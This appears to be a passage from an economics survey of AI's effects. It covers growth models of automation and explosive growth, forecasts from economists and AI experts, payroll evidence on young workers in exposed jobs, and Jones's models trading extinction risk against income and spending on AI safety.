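The 3.6-point figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti report that the minimum gap would shrink to 0.1 points if firms had automated tasks at half the rate the tool's answers imply. Their estimate of the minimum gap has also changed between drafts. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at 5 points.

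They then simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving as they have across private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people at their tasks | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
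| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential task stays human |
| Strength of the feedback between ideas and output | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The number in the last row determines whether growth explodes. It combines the difficulty of finding ideas, the effect of ideas on machines and the investment that extra output pays for. If it is above 1, growth explodes even if the population stays the same. At 0.95, growth does not explode but still climbs toward 19 percent a year, so slowly that people alive today would barely notice. The private business simulation therefore forecasts a long delay before fast growth, rather than permanently modest growth.

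The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are too early. Its useful result is that the explosion comes about forty years after all machines start to improve as fast as computers. A simpler formula that omits the gradual removal of weak links gives a delay of 23 years.

Balsinde's summary suggests that such a delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality and the existential risks of AI. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links, which slow growth, may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one link can be enough to disrupt the whole economy. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology lab decades before AI has much effect on growth.

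### Is the model about AI at all?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that the model has nothing particularly "AI" about it, and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognized all its parts. He accepts it as a way of measuring past automation but thinks that, as a forecast, it leaves out what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years.

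Coey's most important point is that AI may change the idea production function itself. It could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. With everything else in the private business simulation unchanged, raising φ only slightly, from −2 to −1.8, would push the feedback above 1, so growth would eventually explode. That might still take a long time, because even if φ rose to −1, the simpler formula would put infinite income more than a century away, and weak links would delay it further.

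He also expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the profits would be largest. In the model, however, new ideas improve machines at every task at once. Clancy had already answered this argument from Besiroglu by noting that high wages have always rewarded anyone who automated expensive work, yet growth did not speed up.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input whose numbers grow with investment. They would help most if they could do the bottleneck tasks, but then they would amount to faster automation, which the model can already represent. He notes that the model has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so it cannot describe AI that improves itself. He concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and offers no forecast of his own.

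### Machines that do research on machines

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. It divides research into sectors, and progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In a second loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

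In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

This appears to conflict with the calculation in which unlimited software adds 2 percent to GDP because Jones and Tonetti count software as a product that people use alongside everything else, while Davidson and colleagues treat it as the means of producing better researchers. Perfect spreadsheets would not make anyone much richer, but software that can design a cheaper robot removes weak links elsewhere in the economy.

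*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) isolates the software part of the loop by replacing the stock of ideas in the idea production function with software quality. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the effective number of researchers, even with no additional chips. Progress accelerates if this effect outweighs the rising difficulty of further improvements. On the paper's figures it does, and each doubling of quality raises the growth rate by about 31 percent.

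The paper puts the first doubling at about four and a half months and the next at less than three and a half. After 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months in all, the software would be improving ten times as fast as at the start.

The result depends on a small difference between two large and uncertain forces. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only about even odds that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It puts the odds at about 65 percent for a loop in which AI also improves chip technology and about 80 percent for one in which it increases chip production. These odds are not independent support for Davidson and colleagues, because they draw on mathematical work by two of the same economists.

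Faster progress in AI is also not enough to speed up economic growth. AI has to replace people outside the laboratory too, and somebody has to build the machines.

### A workforce that companies can manufacture

Ege Erdil and Besiroglu made the fullest case for explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), two years before their essay with Barnett on automating all work. They name three things that could drive such growth. The first is increasing returns. Doubling the number of factories and workers should double output. If the number of researchers also doubles, their extra ideas make everyone more productive, so output more than doubles. For most of history, a richer society could support more people, and growth sped up as the population grew. This loop weakened in the twentieth century because people cannot reproduce as fast as an economy can grow, but AI workers could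 restore it.

The other two are the speed at which companies could expand an AI workforce and the jump in output from automating many tasks within a short time.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, slow automation and scarce land, energy and capital. They conclude that none clearly rules it out, but that nobody should be highly confident that it will happen.

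The objection about capital can be put into numbers. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of GDP, that its capital is worth two and a half years of GDP, and that 5 percent of this capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8 percent to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5 percent, so the stock grows by 3 percent. If machines did all the work and never improved, output would also grow at 3 percent.

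Most of the acceleration therefore has to come from better machines or more investment. If machines improved by 10 percent a year, roughly as in the computer simulation, output would at first grow by 13 percent a year. Growth would then keep speeding up, because each new machine would produce more than the last and the extra output would fund more investment. If machines didn't improve, 20 percent growth would require investing more than 60 percent of GDP. Owners might invest that much if the returns were high enough, but they would have to give up a great deal of consumption.

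*GATE* (2025), a simulation model for exploring such scenarios, therefore lets investment respond to AI but also includes the costs of expanding capital quickly.

### How fast machines learn physical work

In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Most tasks require someone to act in the physical world. A robot may have to learn a trade at the pace of an apprentice, because the data it learns from arrive no faster. Crops need time to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. Licensing rules protect doctors and plumbers, and much of what lawyers and advertisers do only cancels out the work of their rivals.

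Besiroglu replied that many of these delays would shrink if researchers could apply a thousand times more thinking to them. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. He thought a raw material could stop growth only if it was vital, it had no substitute even with advanced technology, and nobody could increase its supply even tenfold. Clancy answered that no single bottleneck had to be decisive, because different ones would hold back different sectors. The output of sectors without bottlenecks would become so cheap that those sectors no longer made up much of GDP.

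The evidence since 2023 supports Besiroglu's view on cognitive work. The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen far faster than the 1 percent of tasks a year in Clancy's sketch. The index provides little evidence about work like wiring a house or caring for a patient, which Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for at least several decades.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) traces nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to this point. As of mid-2026, Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. In his view, robot software no longer needs new insights, only more data and computing power, and the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

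If he is right about robots, the elasticity between human and machine tasks will stop mattering, because no human tasks will be left to limit growth. The elasticity between other inputs, such as energy and computing, would still matter, and he expects energy to be among the next limits. His date for robots also looks optimistic. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defense research agency, held its 2005 race for them, and driving is a narrow skill compared with everything a builder or a nurse does.

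The blogger also rejects the premise that every task is essential, adding that some work, perhaps dementia care and sports, may stay human without slowing growth because industry can expand without it. An economy that mostly builds more machines could grow very fast without human nurses. But if people want care from other people, they will spend a larger share of their income on it as everything else gets cheaper, and growth in their standard of living will slow toward the rate at which care improves.

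### Wages when machines can do everything

Whether any essential task stays human matters even more for wages than for growth. In the worked example above, machines are free, so their owners earn nothing from them, and workers receive all of the income as long as people do even 1 percent of the tasks. Once machines do the last task too, nobody needs to pay people to work.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations lead to the same split. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. If people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever, capital's share falls to zero and growth slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. If the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share remains a little over a third. In the private business simulation, growth is practically the same in all three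 cases for the next 75 years, so economists could not use growth figures from that period to tell whether labor's share was heading toward 100 percent or zero.

Wages need not fall when labor's share of income approaches zero. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine takes over a task only when it becomes as cheap as the worker. Once machines have taken over every task, people can earn no more than a machine would cost for the same work, which is the ceiling Restrepo derived. As machines improve, they need less time for that work, but each hour of machine time becomes more valuable, and these effects roughly cancel. Wages then rise about as fast as people get better at their tasks, while output grows much faster. However, the model leaves out land, and Restrepo's proof about total wages has the same gap.

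Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh are more pessimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, tasks differ in complexity and machines become able to do harder ones over time. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. If machines eventually become able to do every task that people can, wages collapse, because machines can then do even the last well-paid work for far less than people earned. Wages can also fall before that point if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks without enough capital to work with.

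Individual occupations can reach this point long before the economy does. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. A self-driving car does nearly everything an Uber driver is paid to do, so Jones expects drivers' wages to fall.

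## What economists forecast and what labor data show

Growth models allow almost anything from 2 percent growth to infinite income, depending on a few settings. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups what they expect: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

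Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience and continent. They also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of the 69 economists who finished came from that group.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

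Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

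The scenarios count AI as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. They describe what AI can do but don't specify how much people use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The two AI groups, which Karger and colleagues combine as "AI experts", gave moderate or rapid progress a 62 percent probability, compared with the economists' 61 percent.

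These probabilities are already dated, because AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since the survey began. The slow scenario now looks much less likely for office work, though the change is smaller for robots. But expecting faster AI progress may not change economists' forecasts much. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made about the same economic forecasts.

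### Forecasts of growth and work

Respondents first forecast the economy based on all their own beliefs about AI, and then assuming each of the three scenarios came true. The table shows the median forecasts overall and for the rapid scenario. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

| | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, overall | AI experts, rapid scenario |
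|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2030 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth per year, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |

Even the AI experts' 5.3 percent is far below the explosive growth that other researchers have discussed, which Karger and colleagues put at around 30 percent a year and Clancy and Besiroglu at about 20 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of the survey, notes that the United States last grew faster than the economists' 3.5 percent over a ten-year period in 1992–2001.

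Much of the expected fall in participation comes from an aging population. Economists forecast participation of 59.2 percent for 2050 in the slow scenario, so rapid AI progress accounts for about four percentage points of the fall, or more than 10 million people. They are very unsure of these forecasts. Under rapid progress, their median 80 percent range is 45.5 to 61 percent for participation in 2050 and 1 to 7 percent for growth.

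Economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting so little change. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect people to use generative AI for only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Others cited the time it takes to build power plants and data centers, which growth economists would call weak links.

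These arguments are reasonable for 2030 but weaker for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as people. Economists still expect labor to receive 45 percent of income in that case, compared with about 55 percent today. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the historical charts the survey displayed beside each question.

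### What economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed less about AI's present impact, the speed of adoption and how well AI can replace human services.

Karger and colleagues tested this claim by splitting up the variance in economists' forecasts, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Some of the variance comes from disagreement among economists, and some comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists can disagree or be unsure about which scenario will happen and about what growth would be within a scenario, which makes four parts. For GDP growth in 2030, they are as follows.

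| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What growth will be in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

The top row adds up to about 5 percent of the total variance, and nearly all of it is individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about AI capabilities makes up 0.3 percent of the total variance, or about 2 percent of all the disagreement. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a post on Cowen and Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a summary that mistakenly attributes all 5.2 percent to disagreement about capabilities.

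Economists disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. This disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts because most of them expect capabilities to make little difference to growth.

Economists give rapid progress a 14 percent chance and think it would add about one percentage point to growth in 2030. By a rough calculation, uncertainty about which scenario occurs therefore creates a variance of 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, which is about 5 percent of the total of 2.2. If they expected rapid progress to add ten points and nothing else changed, that variance would be 12, or 85 percent of a new total of about 14.

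So Cunningham and Karger's team could both be right about different people. People who think very capable AI would transform the economy have good reason to argue about when it will arrive, while those who think adoption will take decades can disagree about AI and still forecast 2.5 percent growth.

The decomposition has two weaknesses. First, each scenario combines office work with robotics, so two economists considering the rapid scenario may imagine different machines, and the method counts that as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations departed from the scenarios in similar ways. Second, the 2050 results are less clear because the scenarios only describe AI in 2030, and a world with slow progress until then could still have very capable AI by 2040.

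The survey also did not sort economists by school. The researchers chose most of them for their work on AI, growth or technology, or from leading departments, so the sample probably included few economists of the Austrian school. An economist might expect slow adoption because of Hayek's argument about local knowledge or because of the history of electric motors, and the forecast would look the same in either case.

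### What economists and the public want done

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. The table shows support for five of them.

| Policy | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 62% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
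| Tax on AI's heavy electricity use, paid out to consumers | 31% | 55% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 57% |

The public's forecasts of growth and labor force participation are close to the economists', yet its support for a job guarantee is four times as high, so the forecasts explain little of the difference. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy and still rejected it. They seem to be judging what kinds of work a government can usefully provide, a question on which economists of different schools disagreed long before AI.

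Economists' favorite policy is retraining, but they think it would raise labor force participation in 2030 by only one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, if AI progress is rapid. Several doubted that retraining could keep pace with machines that learn faster than people do.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI already affects employment comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026, revised in August), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

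Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is thus about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs to AI. Older workers show no comparable gap.

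The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to quit or lose them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. One explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which beginners have, more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

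Education is the most serious confounder, because exposed jobs tend to employ graduates and demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. In one version of their analysis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and find a gap of 17.9 percentage points for young workers. The gap shrinks to 9.1 points when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8.0 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

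That adjustment might remove some of AI's real effect if AI harms graduates because it does the work they trained for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which weak demand for graduates does not easily explain. But exposed and unexposed jobs had already followed different paths during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and do not claim that AI caused them.

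### Evidence from other data

The Yale Budget Lab looks for AI's effects across the whole labor market. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that the lab tracks the mix of occupations because large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026, summarized in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. It also found that changes in the mix of jobs had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

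This method is too coarse to rule out the payroll result. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, the effect would equal at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no sign of displacement across the economy. The occupational mix also changes for many other reasons, which could hide or mimic an effect of AI.

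According to Karger and colleagues, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether an employer had adopted generative AI. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, because if AI were replacing beginners, the decline should be largest at the firms that use it. The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

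Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A growing company may buy AI sooner and hire more people, which would hide any jobs lost to it. AI can also reduce hiring at firms that do not use it. A translation agency may lose customers to a rival that uses AI, or stop recruiting because it expects to need fewer translators next year.

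Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Comparisons with the other groups would miss an effect that hit them equally, and unemployment figures do not count graduates who settle for worse jobs.

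Some graduates do seem to be settling for lower-paid work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom could have had a similar effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, so the slump is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

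The largest figure comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that firms never made and names AI as a possible cause.

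The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. That trend would put employment today 1.5 million above its actual level and about 800,000 above its April 2023 level, so more than half of the missing jobs did not exist in April 2023 either. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganized their work around it. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic are more likely causes of the early decline, though AI may have become the main cause since then.

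### How the traditions read the figures

Statistics that show little effect from AI are consistent with John Cochrane's view that even the biggest technological changes leave American growth near 2 percent. Under Basharzad's rule that governments should wait for clear evidence of widespread harm, they also give no reason to act yet. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is more concerned, although he too doubts that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment. He expects occasional rapid upheavals in particular jobs, spread over years and probably decades, with lower pay for many of the people affected.

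The payroll study gives little support to the view, which an Austrian might hold, that interest rates caused the weak hiring of young people. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This result doesn't test Smith's warning about an AI investment crash, which has not happened. Austrians have a better case on wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted by hiring fewer people, with little change in base pay, as one would expect if pay is slow to fall. But employers who hire fewer beginners may also choose better ones, which would keep average pay up too.

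Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, sees the payroll evidence as a reason for urgency. He had said he would now choose AI over 20 of the council's staff, and many of his former colleagues objected. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) answers that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" could prevent an honest response. He estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 people did in his time. He wrote memos and tracked data as a junior staffer in the 1990s, and he thinks AI could easily do 95 percent of that job.

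Furman estimated what AI can do, and employers may use that ability to do more work with the same staff. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased demand for economists, according to EconoTimes.

Furman also points out a weakness in how economists measure exposure. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, have similar training to those at his old council, but he thinks their jobs are safer because they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. A study that gives both groups the same exposure score will mix threatened workers with safer ones, which would usually make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

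### The start of a slow path or a fast one

Figures that show little disruption in 2026 are also consistent with very different futures. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030 all start from the same low use of AI in mid-2026. The table below fills in the years between by assuming that the share of work for which people use AI grows by a constant factor each year within each scenario.

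| Share of all work for which people use AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Mid-2029 | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.9% |
| Mid-2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

In mid-2027 the modest and extreme paths are about one percentage point apart, a gap that could easily be missed in national employment figures. The extreme path becomes obvious in 2028 or 2029. A government that waited for clear evidence of widespread harm would then have a year or two before AI was involved in almost a third of all work. That is less time than the two years of retraining that most economists in the survey support.

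## How growth economists weigh extinction against income

Some growth economists have tried to weigh the income AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. They start from how people trade small risks of death against money, for instance when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. Government agencies use such choices to estimate how much a safety rule is worth.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. In its simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises income, measured as consumption per person, at a rate g and carries a chance δ of human extinction. When society switches the AI off, growth and danger both stop, and if humanity has survived, it keeps its new income permanently. To keep the mathematics simple, the model assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so society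 only has to choose T.

### When to switch the AI off

The best T depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. American agencies value the life of a typical 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million. That is $250,000 per remaining year of life, or roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. Jones calls this ratio v.

One more year of AI costs δ × v, the chance of extinction times the value of what people would lose, and it raises income by g. The loss and the gain both apply to every person in every future year, so the size of the population and the length of the future cancel out. If g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent and v is 6, the year costs the equivalent of 6 percent of income and brings in 10 percent, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.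 Society should switch the AI off when

δ × v = g

which here means when v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly v rises. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, and v rises steadily to 6 + gT after T years. Putting this into the stopping rule and solving for T gives

T = 1/δ − v/g

where v is today's value. With the numbers above, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Income grows about 55-fold (e⁴), and humanity survives with a probability of 0.67 (e^−0.4). American income per person, by comparison, has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

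Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. If δ is 2 percent, the expected loss from even the first year of use is 12 percent and the gain is only 10, so society should never switch the AI on. If δ is 0.5 percent, the formula gives 140 years of use, a 1.2-million-fold rise in income and a 50 percent chance of extinction. Halving the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent increases the total risk, because society uses the AI for so much longer.

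### Why risk aversion changes the answer

Risk aversion, written γ, measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as a person grows richer. With logarithmic utility, γ is 1, and doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar. Doubling income cuts that value to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3.

When γ is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling. Suppose death counts as 0 and the average American life today as 6. With γ at 2, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite income would make life only a sixth better. The value of life also reaches the stopping point much sooner. The table keeps g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent. Jones reports the results for γ of 1, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 comes from the same formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

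| γ | Years of AI | Income multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Risk aversion affects how long society should use the AI, but not whether it should start. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption and the AI brings 10 percent annual growth, a yearly extinction risk above 1.7 percent is too high to start using it, whatever the level of risk aversion.

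People with different incomes will also disagree. Under logarithmic utility, someone who lives on a tenth of average American consumption has a v of 3.7 and should want to use the AI for 63 years. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble.

The more cautious rows also have a problem, because with γ at 2 the formula gives a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and clearly want to go on living. If the curve is wrong at low incomes, it may also be wrong at very high ones. Tom Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* relays Trammell's related point that new products may raise the ceiling. For example, a person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics.

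Houlden also corrects for an assumption that favors AI. In Jones's simple model, a society that switches the AI off never grows again. Houlden lets it keep growing at 2 percent a year and spreads the extinction risk over time. With utility very close to logarithmic, the optimal time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total extinction risk from about 31 to 14 percent.

### AI that makes people live longer

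Jones's second model includes 2 percent growth without AI. Society now either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last column, AI also cuts ordinary mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
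|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For cautious people, infinite income is barely better than 10 percent growth, because both bring them close to the most well-being that income can provide. Longer lives matter far more, because an extra year of life keeps its value as people get richer, while extra income loses value. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk.

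The last column mostly reflects the value of longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the 1 percent annual chance of dying, so a steady stream of good years has a present value of 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, which is a third more. A gamble that yields either four-thirds of the original value or nothing is worth taking as long as the chance of nothing is below 25 percent. Higher income raises that cutoff by the remaining few points.

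In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in a later paper, the median estimate of AI's existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With γ at 2, either risk is too high to accept for 10 percent growth alone but acceptable if AI also doubles lifespans. The case for accepting it therefore depends heavily on whether only a dangerous AI could double lifespans. If ordinary medicine or a narrower AI could bring some of the same gains, society would be risking extinction only for the rest.

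### How much the future counts

Jones finds that longtermists, who put great moral weight on people who will live far in the future, must reject these gambles only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. In that case, when he lowers the discount rate until a year in the far future counts for almost as much as this one, the highest acceptable risk for an AI that brings infinite income falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2. It approaches zero as the discounting disappears.

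If the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. The birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. Jones shows that endless population growth accounts for only part of this result. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting should still accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

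These figures assume that a society that refuses AI today will never lower its mortality, which few longtermists would accept. If it would find the same cures two centuries later, refusing AI means two centuries of shorter lives, while extinction would also eliminate everything after that. With almost no discounting, two centuries are a small part of the total, so the case for risking extinction no longer holds.

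Heavy discounting also has odd consequences. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. He accepts such rates for comparing streams of income but not for comparing lives.

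Discounting also does not settle the moral question of whether extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction. Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

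### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given, since society may not get to choose whether it arrives, and considers how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

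At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the average American produces in a year. How much society should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, or about $13,000 per person, every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

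| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
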